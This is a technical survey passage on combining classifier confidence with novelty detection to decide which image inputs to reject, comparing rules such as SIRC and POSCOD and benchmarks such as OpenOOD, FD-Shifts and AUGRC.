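Setting ε₂ = 1 and ε₁ = ε₃ = c gives the rule based on m / (1 + r). Setting ε₃ = 0, so that rejecting a novel input carries no penalty, gives a threshold on 1 − m + r, which can rank inputs differently. Suppose one input has m = 0.6 and r = 0, and another has m close to 1 and r = 0.6. The answer to the first is wrong with probability 0.40 and the answer to the second with probability about 0.375, so a system penalized equally for every rejection rejects the first input before the second. With ε₃ = 0, the second input is the better one to reject, since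 it is often novel.

### Rules with limits instead of costs

Costs like these are hard to choose because, as Franc and colleagues point out, the loss for a wrong label and the cost of a rejection often have different physical units. They therefore also state the problem in two other ways, both minimising the error rate among accepted ID inputs. One version requires the system to accept at least a certain fraction of ID inputs and at most a certain fraction of novel ones. The other replaces the limit on novel inputs with a minimum share of ID inputs among those accepted, which makes sense only if the designer knows π.

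They prove that all three versions lead to the same kind of score,

1 − m(x) + μ · p_out(x) / p_in(x),

with a threshold λ. The versions differ only in how they determine μ and λ, and in how they treat ties at the threshold. A designer who has both scores can therefore wait until the requirements are known and then choose the weight.

The benefit of combining the scores appears in an example with three known classes on a line, centred at −1, 1 and 3, and novel inputs clustered tightly around 3. The system must accept at least 70 per cent of in-distribution (ID) inputs and at most 20 per cent of novel ones. No threshold on confidence alone meets both limits. The density ratio alone meets them with an error rate of 15.7 per cent on the accepted ID inputs. Combining the two scores with a fixed weight of 0.2 lowers the error rate to 14.3 per cent, and choosing the weight for these particular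 limits lowers it to 13.3 per cent.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, give a formula for the weight in a related problem. They minimise

(1 − α) · (error rate among accepted ID inputs) + α · P_out(x is accepted),

while accepting at least a fraction t_min of ID inputs. The best weight is

μ = α · t_min / (1 − α).

The factor t_min appears because the error rate is averaged over only the accepted ID inputs. With t_min = 0.9, the weight is 0.9 at α = 0.5 and 3.6 at α = 0.8. The result holds for any classifier if 1 − m(x) is replaced with that classifier's expected loss at x.

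On a plot with each input's chance of error on the horizontal axis and p_out(x) / p_in(x) on the vertical axis, the best rejector's boundary is a sloping straight line, and it accepts the inputs below and to the left. A threshold on confidence alone is a vertical line, and a threshold on the density ratio alone is a horizontal one. Both are special cases of the sloping line, and neither is usually the best.

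This formulation does not need π, which is usually unknown and may change over time. The designer can set the threshold using ID data alone, by checking what fraction the system accepts. Narasimhan and colleagues prefer to limit the total number of rejections, as in the definition of joint rejection given earlier, because they find this a more intuitive quantity for users to control. It does depend on π. They attach a price λ to each rejection, which turns the limit into costs:

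c_in = λπ and c_out = c_fn − λ(1 − π), with 1 − c_fn as the cost of an ordinary error.

Moving everything that involves λ to one side shows that the best rejector is a threshold on

[(1 − c_fn) · (1 − m) + c_fn · p_out / p_in] / [π + (1 − π) · p_out / p_in].

The numerator is the harm from accepting inputs like x, and the denominator is how much of the rejection budget it takes to reject them. If c_fn = 1 − π, so that every wrong answer counts equally, the ratio is 1 − m / (1 + r), the chance of a wrong answer. For other values of c_fn, the ratio ranks inputs by harm prevented per rejection.

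### Multiplying the scores

Designers started combining scores before anyone had derived these rules. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) started from a comparison of energy, a novelty score, with MSP on 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs of plants as novel inputs. Energy separated ID from novel inputs better than MSP did, but it was no better at separating correctly classified inputs from novel ones. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to misclassified ID inputs, which helps if all ID inputs should be accepted and hurts if errors should be rejected.

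They wanted a rule that keeps MSP's ability to detect errors and uses a second score only to find additional novel inputs. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), is equivalent to

reject x if (1 − MSP) · (1 + e^(−b(S − a))) > t,

where S is a novelty score that is higher for familiar inputs. They use either the sum of the absolute values of the network's features or the negative size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the ID data. MSP can also be replaced with the negative entropy of the softmax probabilities, with the 1 replaced by that score's maximum. SIRC assumes that S cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, which a designer can check on ID data.

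The constants a and b come from ID data, so SIRC needs no novel inputs. They are a = M − 3D and b = 1/D, where M and D are the mean and standard deviation of S on ID data. For an average ID input, the second factor is 1.05, so SIRC behaves almost exactly like MSP. The factor rises to 2 when S is three standard deviations below the mean, and to 21 when S is six below. An input with an MSP of 0.90 and S three standard deviations below the mean ranks the same as an input with an MSP of 0.81 and average S.

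Xia and Bouganis compare SIRC with two simpler combinations from earlier novelty detectors. Adding a multiple of S to MSP gives a straight boundary, and they find that this loses much of MSP's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Multiplying MSP by S has the same effect among confident inputs, and adding a constant to S changes how the product ranks them. With MSP on the horizontal axis, SIRC's boundary curves and becomes vertical where S is high, so only MSP matters there.

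Xia and Bouganis's objection to a straight boundary is compatible with the proof that the best boundary is a straight line, because the proof concerns a plot of p_out / p_in, whereas they plot a raw feature score, S. If the logarithm of p_out / p_in increases linearly with S, then p_out / p_in is an exponential function of S, and the best boundary looks curved when plotted against S.

This makes it possible to compare SIRC with the best rule directly. Suppose that S is the logarithm of p_in / p_out, that ID and novel inputs are equally common, and that a = 0 and b = 1. The exponential is then exactly r. With a perfect estimate of m, SIRC rejects when

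(1 − m) + (1 − m) · r > t,

and the additive rule rejects when (1 − m) + r > t. SIRC multiplies the evidence of novelty by the chance of an ordinary error, so the evidence counts for little when the classifier is confident. The table shows the largest r that each rule accepts at t = 0.2, along with the rule that requires a 0.8 probability of a right answer.

| m(x) | (1 − m) + r | m / (1 + r) | SIRC |
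|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three rules agree when r = 0, but at m = 0.99 SIRC accepts an input that is 19 times as likely to be novel as ID. Confidence alone fails in this case, where a novel input closely resembles one known class. Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general.

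SIRC's caution is easier to defend when the novelty score is poor. If S is mostly noise, it will make the additive rule reject some clear, familiar inputs, while SIRC will still accept most answers the classifier is confident in. In the 2024 tests by Franc and colleagues, SIRC sometimes did better than the linear rule when both used existing novelty scores, but did clearly worse when both used a good estimate of the ratio.

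### Adding the scores

Narasimhan and colleagues propose using the joint rule directly, with estimates in place of the true quantities. Their "black-box" rule takes any confidence score s_sc and any novelty score s_ood that are already available and will

reject x if (1 − c_in − c_out) · s_sc(x) − c_out / s_ood(x) < 1 − 2c_in − c_out.

This is the joint rule rearranged, with s_sc in place of m and s_ood in place of p_in / p_out. The rule is optimal if both estimates are exact. Otherwise, Narasimhan and colleagues bound its excess risk by a weighted sum of the average errors in the estimated class probabilities and in the estimated probability that an input is ID rather than novel.

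The bound requires s_ood to estimate the ratio itself, not just rank inputs correctly. In novelty detection alone, multiplying the score by 100 requires changing only the threshold. Here, it makes the novelty term 100 times smaller, and the rule turns into Chow's. Most existing novelty scores, including the feature sum that Narasimhan and colleagues borrow from Xia and Bouganis, don't estimate a ratio and have no natural scale. The choice of c_out then partly corrects for the scale of the score and no longer reflects only how bad it is to accept a novel input.

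### What ID data cannot teach

Anyone can apply the black-box rule without novel inputs, but Franc and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that no method that learns only from ID data can guarantee good results, unless it has only one rejector to choose from. Their standard for good results is PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which requires that, given enough ID data, a method comes as close as desired to the best possible rejector, with as high a probability as desired, whatever the distributions of ID and novel inputs. Fang and colleagues had earlier shown the same for novelty detection alone.

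In the example of two classes on a line, data from classes centred at −2 and 2 look the same whether the novel inputs will be centred at 0 or at 6. A method that learns only from those data has to return the same rejector in both cases, however much ID data it has. But the best rejector rejects values of x near 0 in the first case and large values of x in the second.

Franc and colleagues call it "futile" to try to solve the problem from ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions. The theorem no longer applies if a designer assumes, for example, that novel inputs are uniform in some feature space, because that is an assumption about p_out. The result shows that the success of SIRC or the black-box rule depends on what the novel inputs turn out to be, not that either will do badly on real images.

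Both groups therefore add an unlabelled sample from use, which contains ID and novel inputs in unknown proportions. Narasimhan and colleagues train a network with one logit for each known class and one extra output s(x), by minimising

E_in[−log p_y(x)] + E_in[log(1 + e^(−s(x)))] + E_mix[log(1 + e^(s(x)))].

Here E_in is an average over labelled ID inputs, E_mix is an average over the unlabelled mixture, and p_y(x) is the softmax probability of the correct class. The first term trains an ordinary classifier, and the other two train a discriminator between ID inputs and the mixture. After training, e^(−s(x)) estimates p_mix(x) / p_in(x), and the correction from the previous section turns this into an estimate of p_out(x) / p_in(x). The joint rule then uses this ratio and the classifier's softmax probabilities.

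Bitterwolf and colleagues had studied the same training loss for novelty detection, but with a rejector that uses only s(x). The joint rule also compares s(x) with the classifier's confidence. The classifier and discriminator can share features, which saves computation, but training on the mixture then also changes the features that the classifier uses.

This loss does not include the costs, so a designer can train the network once, try many values of λ and keep the best rejector within the budget. Narasimhan and colleagues also describe a "coupled" loss that treats rejection as one more class in the softmax. Its ideal solution rejects when 1 − m + c_out · p_out / p_in > c_in, which is the joint rule with the cost of an error set to 1. The costs are part of that loss, so changing them requires retraining the network.

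They also explain why a shortcut from an earlier method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues does not work here. If the system must reject a fixed fraction of ID inputs, the number of accepted inputs in the mixture falls exactly when the number of accepted novel inputs falls, so a designer can minimise the first without estimating p_out. If the limit is on total rejections instead, the fraction of rejected ID inputs can vary, and the two numbers no longer move together.

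POSCOD, the method by Franc and colleagues, uses the same kind of data but estimates the share of novel inputs differently. The method by Narasimhan and colleagues needs some inputs that are certain not to be novel, whereas POSCOD changes the discriminator's output. An ordinary discriminator can return any probability up to 1 that an input came from the training set. But when the unlabelled sample also contains ID inputs, the correct probability is always below 1, because even the most typical ID input could have come from either sample. If the two samples are equally large and half of the unlabelled inputs are novel, the highest correct probability is 2/3.

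POSCOD therefore uses the formula

P(training set | x) = 1 / (1 + a + e^(f(x))),

where f is a linear function of the classifier's features and a is a number that training also fits. The value of a sets the upper limit at 1 / (1 + a), and from it one can calculate the share of novel inputs in the unlabelled sample. In the example, a is 0.5. The formula is exact if the features of ID and novel inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and otherwise it is an approximation that the designer has to check.

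The method also assumes that the novel distribution is not a mixture that includes the ID distribution. If a tenth of the novel inputs looked exactly like ID ones, we could not tell that they were novel, however much unlabelled data we had. An error in the estimated share changes the relative weight of the two scores, but any constant it adds to the combined score has no effect on which inputs are rejected, because Franc and colleagues set the threshold by the fraction of ID inputs accepted.

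### Ratios that leave out the novel inputs

Some recent methods also rank inputs by a density ratio, but with other distributions in it. In Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, the ratio compares the real data with an idealised version on which a given classifier would do well. The idealised distribution Q minimises

(average loss of the classifier on Q) + λ · (distance between Q and the real distribution P),

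and the system rejects x when Q(x) / P(x) is below a threshold. Without the second part, Q would collapse onto the inputs where the loss is lowest. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the solution is

Q(x) / P(x) = e^(−L(x)/λ) / Z,

where L(x) is the classifier's expected loss at x and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of Q sum to 1.

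If a wrong label costs 1, the best classifier has L(x) = 1 − m(x). The ratio then rises with m(x), so thresholding it is Chow's rule. With λ = 1, an input with m = 0.9 gets 0.905 / Z and one with m = 0.6 gets 0.670 / Z. Changing λ changes the numbers but not the order. Another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, gives

Q(x) / P(x) = 1 + (average loss − L(x)) / λ

when λ is large enough, and this also ranks inputs by their expected loss.

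Despite its name, this density ratio carries no information about novelty. In the one-dimensional example, it is close to its highest value at x = 5, where p_in / p_out is 0.04. The method offers a different way to derive selective classification and a rejector that works on top of an existing classifier. Soen and colleagues estimate L(x) from the classifier's calibrated probabilities, so the score can be only as good as those probabilities.

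Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, lets Q be a distribution over inputs and labels together. The ratio at x is then proportional to the average of e^(−loss/λ) over the possible labels, whereas the earlier version averaged the loss first and then took the exponential. With suitably matched thresholds, the new rejector rejects only inputs that the earlier one would also reject. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label, the average is m + (1 − m) · e^(−1/λ). This again rises with m, so both versions rank inputs as Chow's rule does, and they can rank inputs differently only under other losses.

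Heng and Soh keep novel inputs in view but avoid a separate density for them. Their ratio p_c(x) / p_w(x) compares the inputs that the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong, wherever they come from. Applied to ID inputs alone, it gave Chow's rule. If the second group also contains every novel input, the same calculation with Bayes' rule gives

p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [s / (1 − s)] · constant, with s = m(x) / (1 + r(x)).

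This ranks inputs exactly as the single joint score does, so the ratio of right to wrong answers and the combination of two scores give the same optimum. Heng and Soh see it as a simplification because it avoids having to decide whether an unusual input is novel or just an odd example of a known class.

They estimate the ratio by comparing distances. One of their scores, Δ-KNN, is

log(distance to the k-th nearest misclassified training input) − log(distance to the k-th nearest correctly classified one),

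with distances measured in the network's features. (In practice, they average the logarithms over the k nearest neighbours.) Another, Δ-MDS, does the same with Mahalanobis distances, and assumes that the features in each group follow a normal distribution. Their best results on images come from adding one of these scores to the gap between the two largest logits, with a weight that gives both scores a similar magnitude.

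But the estimates come from training inputs, none of which is novel. The Δ-KNN score is high for an input close to correctly classified examples and low for one close to misclassified examples. An input far from both groups is nearly equally distant from them, so its score is near zero. It can therefore rank above an ambiguous but familiar input, even though any answer to it may be wrong. This matters less in the setting Heng and Soh mainly study, where the style of the inputs changes but the classes stay the same, because every input then has a right answer. For truly novel inputs, estimating the ratio of right to wrong answers requires novel examples in the wrong group, just as the joint rule requires an estimate of p_out.

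## What the benchmarks reward

To compare two rejection scores, a researcher runs both on the same test inputs and checks how well each one ranks the inputs that should be rejected below the rest. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish two ways to label those inputs. The outlier label marks whether an input is novel, and the failure label marks whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Under either label, the system should accept a correctly classified ape and reject a novel animal such as a meerkat. A blurred ape that the classifier takes for a bear is a failure but not an outlier, so the system should reject it only under the failure label.

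### Four groups of test inputs

The common types of test handle that group differently, and some leave out novel inputs altogether.

| Test input | Novelty benchmark | Misclassification benchmark | Open-set benchmark | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, right answer | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| ID, wrong answer | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Near novel | reject | absent | reject | reject |
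| Far novel | reject | absent | usually absent | reject |

Open-set benchmarks belong with the novelty benchmarks here because they usually compute AUROC by comparing all inputs from known classes with inputs from unseen ones, whether or not the classifier labels the known ones correctly. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) do this, for example, in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. *TrustLoRA* (2025), a paper on failure detection, objects that this kind of detection "blindly accepts misclassified samples" from known classes.

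### The cost of rejecting an error

The effect of the outlier label on AUROC can be worked out exactly. Under this label, AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random novel one, with ties counting as half. If a is the classifier's accuracy on ID inputs, the random ID input is one that the classifier gets right with probability a and one that it gets wrong with probability 1 − a. Therefore

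AUROC (outlier label) = a · AUROC(right ID vs novel) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong ID vs novel).

The formula holds for the six inputs from the start of this report. MSP ranks the correct ID inputs above the novel ones in five of six pairs, and the blurred ape above the novel ones in one of two pairs. Accuracy is 0.75, so the formula gives 0.75 · 5/6 + 0.25 · 1/2 = 0.75, as before.

A perfect failure detector scores every right answer above every wrong one. If it also treats ID errors and novel inputs alike, the first AUROC in the formula is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the total is (1 + a) / 2. That is 0.90 for a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy and 0.95 for one with 90 per cent. The detector loses points only for rejecting ID errors, which a user would not see as a mistake. The penalty shrinks as the classifier improves, since there are fewer errors to reject.

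A perfect failure detector can still reach an AUROC of 1 under the outlier label if it ranks right answers at the top, ID errors in the middle and novel inputs at the bottom. If it ranks the errors at the bottom instead, its AUROC falls to a. Separating right answers from wrong ones among ID inputs therefore doesn't raise the AUROC under this label, and every error ranked below a novel input lowers it. This explains why energy gained on MSP by giving ID errors higher scores, as Xia and Bouganis reported.

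A joint test uses the failure label, and its AUROC splits in a similar way. If w is the share of ID errors among all the wrong answers in the test, then

AUROC (failure label) = w · AUROC(right ID vs wrong ID) + (1 − w) · AUROC(right ID vs novel).

Both formulas contain the AUROC for right answers against novel inputs, but they treat ID errors differently. The table shows two invented scores on a test with equal numbers of ID and novel inputs and a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy, so w is one sixth.

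| | Right ID vs novel | Wrong ID vs novel | Right ID vs wrong ID | AUROC, outlier label | AUROC, failure label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Score B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Score A is better at finding wrong answers of both kinds, but score B ranks higher under the outlier label. The failure label is also partly arbitrary, because the weight w depends on how many novel images the researcher put into the test. Here, novel inputs count five times as much as ordinary errors.

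### OpenOOD

Most comparisons of novelty scores on images use the outlier label, and many follow OpenOOD, a shared set of datasets and code. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) cites it as a framework that standardises datasets and measures. The original version, *OpenOOD* (2022), divided novel datasets into near ones, which differ from the training data only in their classes, and far ones, which also differ visibly in style.

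*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to ImageNet and about 40 methods. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the near datasets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones are two sets of digits, a set of textures and a set of scenes. With ImageNet as the known classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which new classes are close in meaning to 1000 varied ones, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near group contains the hard ImageNet classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark and NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-checked images. The far group contains plant photographs from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O.

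In the first version, the outlier images available for training shared classes with the test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps training, validation and test outliers separate, and designers tune their methods on the validation set. The table gives AUROC for six scores, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training inputs in the network's features, and ASH removes the smaller values from the features and rescales the rest.

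| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

No method scores best on every benchmark. ASH leads on ImageNet but is 13 points behind MSP on the near images for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, MSP is within about two points of the best score on the near images but ten points behind on the far ones.

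The ResNet-50 classifies 76.2 per cent of ID images correctly, so a perfect failure detector that treated errors and novel images alike would have an AUROC of 0.881 for separating ID from novel images. On the far images, 11 of the 19 scores that Zhang and colleagues computed for this network do better than that, including the maximum logit. ASH reaches 0.957. Even if it ranked every right answer above every novel image, it would still have to rank ID errors above far novel images at least 82 per cent of the time. Such a score may be excellent at novelty detection, but this AUROC does not measure how well it separates the ResNet's right answers from its errors.

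OpenOOD also reports the share of ID inputs that the system rejects when its threshold catches 95 per cent of novel inputs. This measure, too, counts rejecting a misclassified ID input as a false alarm. Many other studies instead set the threshold so that the system accepts 95 per cent of ID inputs, and report the share of novel inputs it accepts. If the classifier is 76 per cent accurate, at least 19 of every 95 accepted ID inputs are then misclassified, whichever score the designer uses.

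### Who decides what is near

The labels "near" and "far" also vary between studies. OpenOOD counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far from ImageNet, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists both as near. OpenOOD counts TinyImageNet as near to CIFAR-10, while Jaeger and colleagues count it as far. A claim that a score is best on near novel inputs therefore means little without the names of the datasets.

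A test can also favour or handicap a particular score because of how its makers chose the images. To make ImageNet-O hard, its makers chose novel images that a ResNet-50 with MSP detected badly. When Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on it, the ResNet-50 came last, a result that reflects the selection of images more than the quality of the network.

To fix this, they build a separate test for each combination of classifier and score. They take thousands of classes from the full ImageNet collection that are not among the usual 1000, and compute the classifier's average confidence on images of each. They sort the classes by this average, form groups of 1000 neighbouring classes, and pick eleven groups ranging from the easiest to the hardest. They use 150 images per class to sort and 50 others to test. With MSP as the score, all 525 classifiers get worse as the difficulty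 rises, and they end close to chance at the hardest level. Most people would struggle with some of those classes. For example, every classifier labelled more than half of the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that looks very similar.

This removes the bias towards one network, but it changes what a comparison means, since two classifiers at the same level of difficulty are tested on different images. It also keeps the outlier label, so it still penalizes rejecting ID errors.

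### FD-Shifts

Researchers usually say they do this work to catch a classifier's wrong answers before anyone relies on them. Jaeger and colleagues wanted a test that matches this goal, and they identify three pitfalls in existing tests.

One pitfall is that separate research fields use incompatible tests. Work on misclassification detection reports the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, which ignores the classifier's accuracy. A method that changes how the classifier trains also changes which answers are wrong, so each method is scored against different labels. If the training makes the classifier worse and the extra errors are easy to spot, the AUROC goes up. Another pitfall is that most tests use either ordinary test images or new classes, and leave out known classes in altered form, such as blurred photographs, scans from another hospital or unfamiliar breeds. The last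 is that some researchers who say they want to detect failures score their methods on whether an input is an outlier, not on whether the classifier gets it wrong.

ConfidNet illustrates the problem with accuracy. It trains an extra module to predict the probability that the network gives to the true class. The rival method, Monte Carlo dropout, averages the softmax probabilities over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet was better at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.875 for dropout. But dropout raised the classifier's accuracy to 75.5 per cent, against 73.3 for ConfidNet. Dropout also had the better AURC, which reflects both error detection and accuracy, at 0.067 against 0.073 (lower is better).

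The FD-Shifts benchmark uses six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras), CAMELYON-17 (tissue slides from several hospitals) and BREEDS, which regroups ImageNet into 13 broad classes such as "garment" and "equipment". The tests include ordinary images, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, subclasses of known classes that were missing from the training data, slides from new hospitals, and new classes both similar and dissimilar to the known ones. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) of three scores on a vision transformer.

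| Trained on | Tested on | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ordinary images | 0.086 | 0.111 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary images | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| BREEDS | unseen subclasses | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.159 |
| iWildCam | held-out animals (near) | 0.267 | 0.271 | 0.360 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
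| SVHN | held-out digits (near) | 0.147 | 0.146 | 0.124 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers (far) | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.470 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 (far) | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.049 |

When the images show known classes, MSP has the lowest AURC in every row of the table. Outside the table, the maximum logit did slightly better on slides from new hospitals, with an AURC of 0.0610 against 0.0625 for MSP. When the images show new classes, the novelty scores usually match or beat MSP.

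Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they took from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Their baseline is the better of plain MSP and MSP averaged over dropout runs, which gives it some advantage over any single rival. They add that novelty scores lead only on far new classes, except for the Mahalanobis distance on SVHN. But in their results with the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance also ranks first of nine on near new classes for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It ranks only fifth and seventh, respectively, when the novel images are house numbers, which are far. These results support a division between known and new classes better than one between near and far.

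### Dropping the errors

FD-Shifts tests new classes separately from other failures, and for those tests Jaeger and colleagues remove the ID inputs that the classifier got wrong. A score should accept these inputs under the outlier label but reject them under the failure label, which would mix the detection of ordinary errors into a test meant for new classes. Once they are removed, the two labels agree on every input, and AUROC measures only how well a score separates correctly classified ID inputs from novel ones, the quantity that appears in both formulas above.

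Removing misclassified inputs from the evaluation changes the rankings of the scores a great deal when the classifier makes many errors. In the test on held-out animals from iWildCam, Jaeger and colleagues ranked the transformer's nine scores by AUROC with and without those inputs.

| Score | Rank, errors counted as inliers | Rank, errors deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, averaged over dropout runs | 1 | 8 |
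| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 7 | 1 |
| MSP | 8 | 3 |

When trained on all the animals, this transformer classifies only about 70 per cent of ordinary iWildCam images correctly. On SVHN, where it reaches nearly 98 per cent, all nine scores kept the same rank in the test on held-out digits. The decomposition predicts this pattern.

A real system can't delete its errors in advance, so the test on new classes is incomplete by itself. For AUROC, the joint value is a weighted average of the AUROC for ordinary errors and the AUROC for new classes, provided both use the same classifier and ID images. A designer can therefore combine the two results, choosing the weight w to suit the application. Li, Sha and colleagues instead test both kinds of failure together, using measures called DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

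### Confidence that rounds to one

To save disk space, Jaeger and colleagues stored their networks' logits with 16 bits per number instead of the usual 32. MSP became much worse at detecting errors. They traced this to rounding in the softmax and found that the same thing happens with 32 bits.

A 32-bit number can't represent every value just below 1. If the other classes' combined probability is below roughly 0.00000005, the computer stores the top probability as exactly 1. With two classes, this happens when the top logit leads by more than about 17. Inputs with leads of 18 and 30 then get the same top probability, although the network is far more confident about the second. With 64 bits, such ties begin only at a lead of about 37. The table shows how often rounding errors occurred with 32 bits and how they affected MSP's AUROC for detecting misclassified ordinary test images.

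| Network and dataset | Rounding errors, 32 bits | AUROC, 32 bits | AUROC, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| Transformer, BREEDS | 53% | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Transformer, SVHN | 47% | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 0.901 | 0.903 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The handicap is greatest for accurate, very confident networks. It affects only scores computed from the softmax, not the maximum logit or the Mahalanobis distance. Any comparison on transformers with MSP computed in the usual way may therefore have made the novelty scores look better than they are. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits first, or dividing them by a constant before the softmax.

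### From AURC to AUGRC

AURC is also flawed, because it gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a paper that shares several researchers with FD-Shifts. At each threshold, AURC uses the error rate among the accepted inputs, so a single error makes that rate very high when the system accepts only its most confident answers.

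In a test with 1000 inputs, an error on the highest-scoring input adds 0.0075 to AURC, while one in the middle of the ranking adds 0.0007, about an eleventh as much. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, which gives the chance that an input leads to an accepted wrong answer. The area under the resulting generalised risk-coverage curve is called AUGRC. In the same test, an error on the highest-scoring input adds 0.0010 to AUGRC, and one in the middle adds 0.0005.

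AUGRC also has an exact relation to accuracy and ranking. If a is now the accuracy on the whole test, including any novel inputs, and AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2.

AUGRC is half the probability that, for two inputs drawn at random, both answers are wrong, or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. For the six inputs at the start of this report, the accuracy a is 1/2 and the AUROC is 8/9, so AUGRC is 0.153. AUGRC falls whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

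AURC can favour a method with both worse accuracy and worse ranking, and Traub and colleagues found a real case. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers, which trains the network to reserve part of its confidence for abstaining, had better accuracy and ranking than the entropy score from dropout, but AURC favoured the dropout score. The cause was a few of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, the ones made with the highest confidence. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring labelling mistakes.

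When Traub and colleagues reran FD-Shifts with 13 scores on convolutional networks, the three best scores changed on five of the six datasets. They still found that no score consistently beat MSP, although dropout improved it in most settings. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, MSP had a lower (better) AUGRC than the maximum logit on ordinary images, at 0.055 against 0.066. When the new classes came from TinyImageNet, the maximum logit did better, at 0.195 against 0.203.

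The formula also shows that the score can account for little of these numbers when a test contains many novel images. In the test with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the novel ones, only 20.6 per cent of the images left after deleting ID errors have right answers. MSP's AUGRC is 0.334, of which 0.315 is the second term, which no score can reduce. The maximum logit's AUGRC is 0.337, and the difference between the two comes entirely from the remaining 0.02.

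AUGRC suits comparisons across all thresholds. Traub and colleagues recommend the older measure when, for example, a doctor has received an accepted answer and wants to know the error rate among accepted answers. They also suggest computing only part of the area under the curve in some settings, such as a hospital that would never reject more than a third of its cases.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses both AURC and AUGRC to compare scores on four image datasets. It replaces the manual division into near and far with three groups, based on the distance between datasets in the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Simple scores based on probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images on both convolutional networks and transformers. The best scores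 for novel images depended on the network and the distance. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance increased.

They then tried to predict which scores would work well for a new classifier without using any novel images. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly the training inputs cluster by class in the network's features, and returns a shortlist of scores. When they moved from one type of convolutional network to another, the shortlist cut the excess AUGRC over the best available score by 55 to 80 per cent, compared with always using the best single score. This comparison is generous because it uses the best score on each shortlist, and a designer without novel data wouldn't know which one that is.

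### When novelty is the target

Zhang and colleagues defend the outlier label by arguing that a classifier with novelty detection should recognise whether an input belongs to any known class and, if so, name the right one. They regard naming the class as the job of any classifier and recognising known classes as the "unique focus" of novelty detection, so OpenOOD reports accuracy in a separate column. On this view, the score should accept any input from a known class, even one the classifier mislabels.

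The outlier label also has the practical advantage of not depending on the classifier, so all methods are evaluated on the same test set. The failure label changes whenever a method changes the classifier's answers, which was the difficulty with ConfidNet. Jaeger and colleagues reply that the outlier label is unclear for inputs such as an ape of an unfamiliar breed. OpenOOD assigns the label by class. Its "full-spectrum" tests add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID side, and the detector should accept them all.

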